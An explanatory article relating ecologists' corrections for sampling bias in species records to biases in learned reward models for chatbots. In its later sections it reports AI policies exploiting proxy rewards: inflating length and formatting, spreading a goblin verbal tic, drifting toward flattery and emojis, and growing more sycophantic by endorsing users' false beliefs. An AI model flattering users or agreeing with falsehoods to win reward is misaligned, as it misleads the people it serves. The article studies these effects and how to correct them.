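# Correcting sampling bias in learned reward models with methods from ecology

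## Wildlife records, preference data and sampling bias

Sampling bias is the distortion that arises when observers cover some places or kinds of cases more intensively than others. Ecologists and developers of AI chatbots both have to deal with it. Ecologists map where a species lives from records of sightings, which cluster near roads. Developers learn what people want from records of which answers they liked, and people give feedback more readily in some conversations than in others.

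The developers use those records to fit a reward model, which is a model trained on human feedback to score an AI system's responses. They then train the chatbot to score well. This causes problems when the reward model has learned to reward an incidental feature, a property that accompanies preferred responses in the data but isn't a reason for the preference. Response length is often suspected of being such a feature, as is the type of conversation in which people click "like". Ecologists have developed corrections for the equivalent error in their maps, and several are similar to methods used in reward modelling. How much these corrections can help depends on what the records contain, particularly whether they include failures.

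### Two kinds of wildlife record

In a planned survey, an ecologist searches a patch of land and records whether or not she finds the species. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, give the example of a surveyor who spends an hour in a square kilometre and counts what she finds. Such surveys produce presence–absence data, which show whether the species was found at each place visited. Fithian and Hastie point out that "absence" is slightly too strong a word, because an animal may be there and escape notice.

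Surveys are expensive and yield few records of rare species. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014) uses data from more than 32,000 survey sites for eucalypts in southeastern Australia, yet 4 of its 36 species were found at fewer than 20 sites. Ecologists therefore often fall back on presence-only data, which show where people found a species but not where they looked and failed to find it. These data include museum and herbarium specimens and sightings reported by motorists and hikers. Fithian and Hastie reproduce a map of koala records clustered around roads and cities, a pattern they attribute mostly to the habits of people.

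Presence-only records contain no absences, so the modeller needs something else to compare them with. Modellers usually use background data, a sample of the conditions available in the region, commonly drawn at random from the whole map. In *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) stress that background points describe the conditions available to the species, not places where it is absent. The fitted model picks out whatever distinguishes the sighting locations from the background. If sightings cluster near roads and towns, and the roads follow ridges and the towns stand on fertile soil, the model will associate the species with ridges and fertile soil even if it prefers neither.

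A second, independent record lets researchers measure the distortion. *Two decades of Landsat images reveal spatial and temporal dynamics of invasion* compares volunteers' records of leafy spurge, an invasive plant, with occurrences that a neural network detected in satellite images. The volunteers' records were 2.6 km from a major road on average, and half were within 1 km. The satellite detections were 3.7 km away on average, and half were within 3 km. But the satellite detections were also closer to roads than expected by chance. Some of the association with roads is therefore probably real, and a correction that removed all of it would discard accurate information about where the plant grows.

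### Sightings as a thinned process

The statistical picture behind most of the ecological corrections starts with every individual of a species as a point on a map. An inhomogeneous Poisson process is a model that scatters such points at random and independently, with a density that varies from place to place. That density is the intensity $\lambda(s)$, the expected number of individuals per unit area near location $s$. Now suppose that observers report each individual with probability $b(s)$, which depends on the place, and that they catch or miss each one independently of the rest. Statisticians call this random deletion of points thinning. The points that survive form another Poisson process, with intensity

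$$\lambda_{\text{sightings}}(s) = \lambda(s)\, b(s).$$

The number of sightings in each place is the product of true abundance and sampling effort, which is how intensively the place was observed. If effort doubles and abundance stays the same, the number of sightings roughly doubles.

The product can rank habitats in the wrong order. Suppose a roadside wood holds 10 koalas per square kilometre and passers-by report one in 50 of them, while a remote forest holds 40 per square kilometre and only one in 400 is reported. The wood will show 0.2 records per square kilometre and the forest 0.1, so the wood looks twice as good despite having a quarter of the koala density. Real differences in effort can be far larger. Fithian and colleagues estimate from their fitted model that $b(s)$ ranges from about 3 in 1,000 near Sydney to about 3 in 10 million in the rugged inland, a ratio of 10,000.

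Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two terms, which cannot be fully separated using sightings alone. If there were twice as many trees everywhere and observers were half as likely to report any given tree, the records would have exactly the same distribution. Presence-only data can therefore give relative abundance at best. A related problem affects any feature that influences both terms. In Fithian and Hastie's koala example, if koala numbers depend only on elevation and reporting depends only on distance from roads, a modeller can still recover the effect of elevation. But even with more sightings, the modeller could not tell whether koalas avoid roads, because any effect of roads on koala numbers is added to the effect of roads on reporting.

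### From choices to a reward model and a policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to build a reward model. A person reads a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, and picks one. Developers call the accumulated records preference data: records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. To turn them into scores, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

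$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Each example raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

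The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that one can therefore add any function of the prompt to the reward without changing the probability of any choice. So the data determine how responses to the same prompt compare with each other, but not how a good response to one prompt compares with a good response to another. This resembles the ecologists' missing constant, except that presence-only records leave one number undetermined for the whole map, while preference data leave one undetermined for every prompt. The comparison follows from the algebra, and neither Fithian and Hastie nor Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make it.

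The last step is to train the policy, the language model that developers want to produce responses the reward model scores highly. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

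where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the reward model came from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts with the reward model in place of human judges. Lambert calls such a reward a proxy at best. This makes a biased reward model rather worse than a biased map. A map with an error in it sits there until someone reads it, whereas the training of a policy is a search for high scores, and any response that the reward model overrates is a place where the search can end up.

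### Three kinds of feedback

Besides choices between two responses, developers collect human feedback as ratings of single responses and as signals that record only successes. None of the reward modelling works covered here sorts feedback by ecological data type, so the matching below is an inference from what each kind of record contains.

**Positive-only signals.** A copy, a share or a "like" marks a success, but the absence of one is ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models such a signal as $Y = Y^* \times T$, where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user was satisfied and $T$ is 1 if the user was disposed to act on it. People copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy a reply from an open-ended chat, even one they enjoyed. If satisfaction and the disposition to act are independent given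 the prompt and response, the probability of a copy is the probability of satisfaction times the propensity, which is the probability that a given response receives feedback at all. This is the thinned process again, with propensity in place of sampling effort, so copies and likes are the counterpart of presence-only data.

The analogy is imperfect, and the difference favours the developer. A chat service can log every response it displayed, including those nobody copied, whereas a botanist working from herbarium sheets has no record of the trips on which collectors found nothing. An uncopied response is therefore more informative than a random background point, and is perhaps best treated as a site that someone visited but searched with unknown effort.

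**Ratings of every response shown.** If raters mark each response from 1 to 5, the data include bad responses as well as good ones, as in a presence–absence survey. The resemblance is close only if the raters mark everything. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a public chatbot also record both outcomes, but pressing them is optional, and annoyed users may be quicker to press than content ones. If so, a user's opinion of a response affects whether it is recorded at all. Raters may also use the scale differently, so that one rater's 4 is another's 3, a problem that doesn't arise when a survey records only whether a species was present.

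**Choices between two responses.** The rater sees both responses, so the rejected one has been looked at and passed over, which makes these data similar to presence–absence data. But the rejected response may still be good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and that both may be correct or both wrong. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer one response. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, then reduced the answers to a simple choice for training. The ecological equivalent would be a survey in which ecologists visited plots in pairs and recorded only which plot in each pair had more koalas. They could learn a good deal about what koalas like, but nothing about whether koalas are common.

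### A simulated species in Ontario

Phillips and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the record includes failures. They used an artificial species in Ontario, Canada, whose true distribution they knew because they had defined it. The species is certain to be present wherever every environmental variable lies in the middle 40% of that variable's range. Each variable outside that band multiplies the probability of presence by a factor that falls to 0.7 at the extreme.

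They then sampled the province unevenly, roughly following the distribution of people and roads. Sampling effort was uniform across the southern quarter, fell gradually to the north, and was $b$ times lower across the northern half. They tried values of $b$ from 1 to 100. (This $b$ is a single ratio, unlike the $b(s)$ of the thinned process, which is a probability at each place.) At each sampled site, they recorded a presence or an absence at random according to the species' true probability of being there, and they continued until they had 200 presences.

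They fitted two models to each data set, both with boosted regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. One model used the 200 presences and the absences collected along with them. The other used the same 200 presences and 10,000 background points drawn uniformly from the whole province.

When sampling effort was 50 times higher in the south, the presence–absence model's map still looked like the true map, while the presence-only map appeared "only weakly related" to it. The presence–absence predictions stayed highly correlated with the truth even when effort was 100 times higher in the south, but the correlation for the presence-only predictions dropped quickly as the bias grew.

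The reason is easy to see with a single type of site. Fifty times the effort brings in about fifty times the presences and also about fifty times the absences, so the proportion of presences stays where it was. Presence-only data have no absences to grow in step. The background points cover the province evenly, and several of Ontario's environmental variables change steadily from south to north, so the surplus of southern records comes out of the model as a preference for southern conditions. (The remedy that Phillips and colleagues propose, target-group background, replaces the random points with all records of similar species, which share the observers' bias.)

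A ratio of 50 is modest compared with some real collections. Phillips and colleagues cite examples in which sampling intensity varies by a factor of tens of thousands, and the Sydney estimate is of the same order. The simulation also favours the presence–absence model in some respects. It covers one species, which responds to each variable independently of the others, and this suits the model's simple trees. By design, it also meets the two conditions under which theory predicts this robustness: every part of the province received some sampling effort, and presence depended only on variables available to the model.

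### Two conditions behind the robustness

Phillips and colleagues take the conditions from a machine-learning paper, Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. It is a useful bridge between the fields, because it treats the mapping of an animal species and the prediction of a drug's side effects as one problem. Let $x$ be the measured features of a case, $y$ its outcome, and $s = 1$ if the case gets into the data. The conditions are:

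1. Overlap: every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data, so $P(s=1 \mid x) > 0$ for every $x$.
2. Conditional independence: among cases with the same measured features, the outcome has no bearing on which ones get into the data, so $P(s=1 \mid x, y) = P(s=1 \mid x)$.

Bayes' rule does the rest:

$$P(y \mid x, s=1) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(s=1 \mid x)} = P(y \mid x).$$

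The second condition lets the two selection terms cancel, and the first rules out division by zero. The outcomes recorded at any given $x$ therefore occur in the right proportions, however uneven the sampling. Sparse coverage only makes the estimate noisier, and more data reduces the noise. Zadrozny tested this on a standard census data set by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. For logistic regression, the extra error from uneven sampling shrank as the sample grew.

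A Bradley–Terry reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between two scores. We can infer in a short step that the same derivation applies to it if $x$ stands for the prompt with both responses and $y$ for the choice.

The original argument for the guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent the true relation, as Fan, Davidson, Zadrozny and colleagues point out in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier’s Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. A model that cannot represent it will fit best where the data are most plentiful, so uneven sampling still affects it. This also explains why Zadrozny had classed decision trees among the methods that uneven sampling affects, while Phillips and colleagues, in the Ontario study, counted their boosted trees among those it does not. According to Fan and colleagues, the effect of uneven sampling depends on the data set as well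 as the method, so neither classification is right in general.

Conditional independence is the harder condition to meet. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a pioneer plant, which grows on disturbed ground. It is more common near roads and towns than the climate alone would suggest, and observers are concentrated in the same places. Unless the model includes disturbance as a variable, the plant's presence and observer effort remain linked and the condition fails. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a very similar condition for preference data, which they call unconfoundedness. Chatbot users often write the prompts whose answers they then judge. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and happen to like jargon, while other users ask other questions and have other tastes. A reward model with no information on who was judging will learn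 one group's taste for jargon as a general preference. In both cases, the remedy is to measure the missing variable (disturbance for the plant, expertise for the users) and include it in the model, which is often difficult.

Overlap has to be weakened for text, because nobody will ever collect a judgement on every possible response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead require that every combination of the features that matter to people has some chance of appearing. Even this weaker condition can fail. Questions about work tend to get formal replies, and if they got only formal replies, the data would contain no evidence of how people judge informal answers about work.

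The harm done by uneven sampling therefore depends on the kind of feedback. Suppose users are equally pleased with factual answers and chat replies but copy the factual ones ten times as often. A reward model that treats copies as approval will score the factual answers much higher, and a larger log will make its estimates more precise without correcting the error. If raters instead label every response they are shown, or choose between two, a tenfold difference in coverage makes the estimates for chat replies noisier but does not bias them, as long as overlap and conditional independence hold. These kinds of feedback protect only against differences in sampling effort. If raters favour longer answers, the reward model will reproduce that preference even if both conditions hold.

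## How incidental context gets into a learned reward

A reward model can learn raters' preference for long answers even when the sampling is sound, and it can pick up other incidental features too. These features enter by four main routes: they accompany good responses, they mark the situations in which people choose to give feedback, they come from the people who write the prompts, or they come from the model that generated the responses. Training then tends to amplify their influence, first in the reward model and again in the policy.

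### Features that accompany good responses

Thorough answers are usually longer than careless ones, so a reward model that scores length will agree with one that scores thoroughness on most preference data. Training on that data does little to favor the model that scores thoroughness. Reward models can learn to reward verbal habits in the same way, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes.

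In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases caused little alarm, but GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one, and a second analysis found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

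The instructions explain part of this, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins even without being rewarded for it. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Both sets of outputs answered the same tasks, so the difference can't be due to creatures appearing in tasks that earn high rewards anyway. It could be due to something else the creature outputs had in common, such as a more playful style, in which case the goblins would be an incidental feature. OpenAI does not say whether human judgements went into the signal, or why the signal favoured goblins over other kinds of whimsy.

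The habit also spread. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but over the course of training creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Playful outputs earned high rewards and some of them contained goblins, so the model produced more goblins. Some of its outputs then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and this made the habit stronger still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

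OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to the model's prompt in Codex. Correcting the reward alone would probably not have been enough by then, because the fine-tuning data also contained creature mentions.

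### The situations in which people give feedback

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that Meta built for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The chatbot's main reward model was trained on raters' choices between two replies. The team also trained smaller models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as send another message within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals agreed well with the main reward model. The team still decided against using the predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, because the smaller models had learned too much about when people react.

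Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up model favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, and the model learned to favour flattery. The end of a conversation is rather like a roadside in the koala records. (The comparison is an inference from the two kinds of record; Nie and colleagues do not make it.)

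Two more biases came from the conversation as a whole. The models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. The ratio of positive to negative labels also differed so much between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict the labels well by recognising the type and ignoring the quality of the reply.

The harm from this is less obvious, because the policy cannot change the type of conversation it is in or the user's mood three messages ago, and a bonus that applies equally to every possible reply does not affect which one scores highest. But if the reward model recognises the type of conversation partly from the reply, the policy could raise its score by flirting with someone who wanted a picture. The team used the two signals only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies when choosing examples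 for fine-tuning.

Meta's main reward model had a related problem. Choices between two replies to a prompt don't determine what constant is added to all of that prompt's scores, and in this model the constants varied with conversation length, with longer conversations receiving systematically lower scores. When the team looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, it got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. It switched to the prompts whose replies varied most in score. Adding a constant to every reply's score doesn't change the variance, so the undetermined constants don't affect this measure.

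### The people who write the prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme case of users' purposes shaping their prompts. Raters who cared about helpfulness and raters who cared about harmlessness each saw only the kind of prompt that matched their goal. When the prompt and the goal were mismatched, the resulting reward models were right just under 55% of the time.

A prompt can also reveal what the user believes, as when someone asks why all the so-called experts lie about climate change. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study what follows if raters prefer answers that go along with such beliefs. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They suggest two reasons why raters might encourage it. An agreeing answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief. Or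 the rater may be making the same mistake as the user, which is most likely when the rater is the user. They therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when people judge the answers to their own prompts than when independent raters judge them.

The bias they describe favors whichever side of a debate the prompt is on. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from the left and the right could therefore still teach a reward model to favor agreement.

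### The model that generated the responses

Preference data often pair responses from a fixed set of models, and some of those models are much better than others. In one video benchmark examined in *IsoVRBench* (2026), the generator Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%. *IsoVRBench* tests a predictor that is given only the identities of the two generators and picks whichever won more often against the other in a separate part of the data. This predictor matches 74.1% to 78.2% of the human choices, depending on the benchmark. On every benchmark it is more accurate than VideoReward, the reward model that did best on average in the paper's own test. The paper also finds that VideoReward gains accuracy on another benchmark by recognising the generator.

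The predictor's answers are sound, since better generators do make better videos, but information about which generator made a video is useless for training a policy, where every response comes from the same model. A reward model that has learned to recognise a good generator's style could even harm training, because the policy can copy the style without the quality. The evidence comes from video benchmarks, and whether text reward models rely on the generator's identity to the same degree is an open question.

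The choice of models that generate the responses also limits which preferences raters can express. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, an analysis of seven preference datasets, separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters show. If no model ever contradicts a user, for instance, the data lack overlap on that behavior and can't show how raters would judge it.

Models can also pass on their habits without any help from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before their reward model scored it, so that it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the policy imitating earlier turns of the conversations in its training prompts. The reward could still have had an indirect effect, since a reward model that favored an exuberant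 tone might have encouraged emojis along with it.

### Amplification in the reward model

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three open datasets to measure how a slight imbalance in the data grows. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, with instructions to make one of them worse. In all three, the longer response was preferred somewhat more than half the time. The researchers then trained a reward model on each dataset, generated eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and score.

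| Dataset | Longer response preferred in the data | Correlation of length with score | Longer response scores higher (converted) | Mean length before and after policy training, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | about 76% | 100 → 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | about 69% | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | about 73% | 59 → 94 |

The fourth column converts each correlation into a percentage so that the two can be compared. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the longer of two random responses scores higher with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that WebGPT's 56% became about 76%. The dataset with the mildest imbalance also produced the strongest correlation, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. As further evidence, when Singhal and colleagues balanced the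 RLCD data by length, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Their own explanation is that reward models learn from a few easy examples. They tracked the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses for every training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. The preferred response was usually longer in the minority of pairs that the model got confidently right, and the rejected response was nearly always longer in those it got confidently wrong. Quality is harder to judge from text than length, so the model may rely on length instead. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices correctly, about six points more than the rule "pick the longer one".

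These were small models by today's standards, but the problem persists in larger ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on a more recent dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and richer styles. When the correct answer was longer or more heavily formatted, the reward model chose it 87.6% of the time. With matched styles, accuracy was 70.6%. When the wrong answer had the richer style, accuracy fell to 42.4%, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to both the data and the learning process, because surface cues do predict which response people chose in the training data, and training finds a solution that exploits them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates one feature at a time, compares models' preferences with people's, and similarly concludes that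 standard training turns subtle quirks of the data into misaligned preferences.

### Amplification in the policy

Training the policy enlarges the feature again. The last column of the table shows how much longer responses became. To work out how much of the increase in reward came from this added length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvement at a given length made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit and had less room to grow.

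They then discarded the reward model and trained the policy on a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the result to the starting model's answers 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary training. On RLCD the figures were 64% for the length formula and 63% for ordinary training. Rewarding only length thus seemed to work about as well as using the reward model, though the judges may themselves have been biased towards length. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer answers, but these won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. So training for length must have changed something else that the judges liked, perhaps the amount of detail. Length is partly a sign of quality and partly incidental, which makes it hard to correct for.

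Meta saw a policy overshoot in production. The reward model scored version 12 of its chatbot above the previous version 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, when 50% to 65% was normal for a successful version. The figure was only 43.7% on internal traffic. Emoji use rose sharply, and one of the two main measures of user engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning that the policy has moved outside the range where the reward model is reliable.

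Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition under which this kind of training makes a behaviour more common. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief in a prompt and 0 if it corrects it. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty for drifting is the starting model with every response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}.$$

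The change in the frequency of agreement follows directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. When the penalty $\beta$ is large, the policy moves only a little, and this condition reduces to comparing average rewards. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, since a model that almost never agrees with the false belief has little agreement to amplify.

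A slight preference among raters can greatly change a model's behavior after training. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 56% of the time. A reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly would score agreement 0.24 points higher than correction. If all agreeing answers score the same and so do all corrections, the formula puts agreement after training at 35% with $\beta = 1$ and at 83% with $\beta = 0.1$. The amplification in this example comes entirely from optimizing for high scores, because the reward model matches the raters' preferences without error.

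To trace the reward back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair contains one agreeing response, $y_1$, and one correcting response, $y_0$. The statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, taken over the responses the starting model would give:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right].$$

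If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly and there is enough data, agreeing responses earn a higher average reward exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. If the formula is only approximately right, a positive $B(x)$ still guarantees this if it outweighs the error in the predicted choices.

Light training can make a policy less sycophantic even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections with probability 60%, but the tenth correction is so good that it wins 99% of its comparisons. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B(x)$ is about −0.09, so light training will make the policy slightly less sycophantic. Strong optimisation can still make it more sycophantic, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards may outweigh everything else.

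To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. For every question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, drawing more samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

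These experiments test the step from reward to behaviour, but they do not measure $B(x)$ in human raters, which would require many judgements on mixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues' best evidence for a tilt among raters is a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

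## Matching the comparison data to the bias: target-group background in ecology

Target-group background leaves the sightings of a species as they are and replaces the random background points with records of similar species. Both sets of points then cluster around the same roads and towns. The model is fitted to distinguish the two sets, so it does not learn a bias that they share.

Phillips and colleagues argue on practical grounds for changing the background points rather than the sightings. Modellers could instead discard some sightings from well-visited places or survey the neglected ones. But they seldom know how much effort went into each place, so they can't tell how many records to discard. Many species also have few records to spare. (In the data that Phillips and colleagues used, the median species had 57 and the rarest had 2.) New surveys can't fill every gap either. Where farmers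 have cleared the forest from fertile land, no survey will find forest species, and the records will go on overrepresenting poor soils. Background points are easy to generate by comparison, and changing them loses no information about the species.

Matching the background is simple when modellers know where observers searched. If collectors drive along roads, stop at random and search up to 100 metres from the road, the background should be a random sample of the land within 100 metres of a road. Modellers rarely know this much, so Phillips and colleagues instead use records from a target group, a set of species that the same people record by the same methods, such as birds or vascular plants. Each record shows that someone searched there. Modellers could also model search effort from these records and draw the background from that model, but in a preliminary comparison this did clearly worse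 than using the records directly.

### Why the fitted model ranks sites correctly

Phillips and colleagues prove that, under one main assumption, a model with a matched background ranks sites by the true probability that the species is present. The proof is easiest to follow if it starts with unbiased records. Let $x$ stand for the environmental conditions at a site, and let $y = 1$ if the species is present. A fraction $p$ of the training points are sightings, marked $z = 1$, and the rest are background points, marked $z = 0$. Sightings come from sites where the species is present, and background points come from all sites:

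$$P(x \mid z=1) = P(x \mid y=1), \qquad P(x \mid z=0) = P(x).$$

A model that learns to tell sightings from background estimates $P(z=1 \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(z=1 \mid x) = \frac{p\,P(x \mid y=1)}{p\,P(x \mid y=1) + (1-p)\,P(x)}.$$

Bayes' rule also gives $P(x \mid y=1) = P(y=1 \mid x)\,P(x)/P(y=1)$. After this substitution $P(x)$ cancels, leaving

$$P(z=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + r/P(y=1 \mid x)}, \qquad r = \frac{1-p}{p}\,P(y=1).$$

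Because $r$ is the same at every site, the model's output rises with the probability of presence and ranks sites correctly, but it is not proportional to that probability. If half the training points are sightings and the species lives at 20% of sites, $r$ is 0.2. A site with a 40% probability of presence then scores 0.67 and a site with a 10% probability scores 0.33, so a fourfold difference in probability becomes a twofold difference in output. Recovering the actual probabilities would require the species' overall prevalence, which presence-only data cannot supply.

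Now let $s = 1$ mark the sites that observers sampled, and draw both the sightings and the background from those sites alone. Every step goes through as before with $s = 1$ added to the conditions:

$$P(z=1 \mid x, s=1) = \frac{1}{1 + r'/P(y=1 \mid x, s=1)}, \qquad r' = \frac{1-p}{p}\,P(y=1 \mid s=1).$$

The new constant $r'$ is also the same everywhere. The last step uses conditional independence, the same condition that protects presence–absence data. If it holds, then $P(y=1 \mid x, s=1)$ equals $P(y=1 \mid x)$, and the ranking no longer depends on effort, even though nobody has measured it. If the sightings are biased but the background points are drawn uniformly at random, the same algebra gives a ranking by $P(y=1 \mid x)\,P(s=1 \mid x)$, the product of suitability and effort that distorted the presence-only maps in the Ontario simulation.

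Conditional independence holds if the model includes every variable that affects the species, or every variable that affects where observers go. Leaving out a variable that affects both can bias the model, as it would for Phillips and colleagues' pioneer plant, which grows on disturbed ground. Suppose two climates suit the plant equally, and a tenth of the land in each is roadside. The plant grows at 40% of roadside sites and 10% of other sites, so it occupies 13% of the land in both climates. In the first climate, 90% of the sites observers visit are roadside, and in the second, 50% are. Observers will find the plant at 37% of the sites they visit in the first climate and 25% in the second. A model that includes climate but not disturbance will therefore rank the first climate higher, however well its background data match the sampling bias in the sightings.

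Adding disturbance to the model solves this problem. It also shows that target-group background can remove the observers' preference for roads without removing the plant's. The plant really is four times as common on roadsides. If the target group has no preference for roadsides, its records will reflect only the observers' habits, and the correction will preserve the fourfold difference.

### The maximum-entropy version

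The proof above covers models that separate sightings from background. Maxent, a program ecologists widely use for presence-only data, instead estimates a probability distribution over all the sites on the map. It requires the average of each environmental variable, such as temperature or rainfall, under that distribution to match its average at the sightings. Many distributions meet this requirement, and Maxent picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread.

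FactorBiasOut is the version of Maxent for biased records. Let $d(t)$ be the species' true distribution over sites $t$, and let $v(t)$ be the distribution of observers' visits. Sightings then come from the product $v(t)\,d(t)$, rescaled to sum to one. FactorBiasOut searches for a distribution $q$ whose product with $v$ matches the averages at the sightings, and among all the candidates it chooses the one that minimises

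$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(vq \,\|\, v\big),$$

where $vq$ is again rescaled. This quantity measures how far the predicted sightings depart from the pattern of visits. Visits are a sensible starting point, because sightings of a species that lived everywhere in equal numbers would simply follow them. If visits are uniform, FactorBiasOut reduces to ordinary Maxent.

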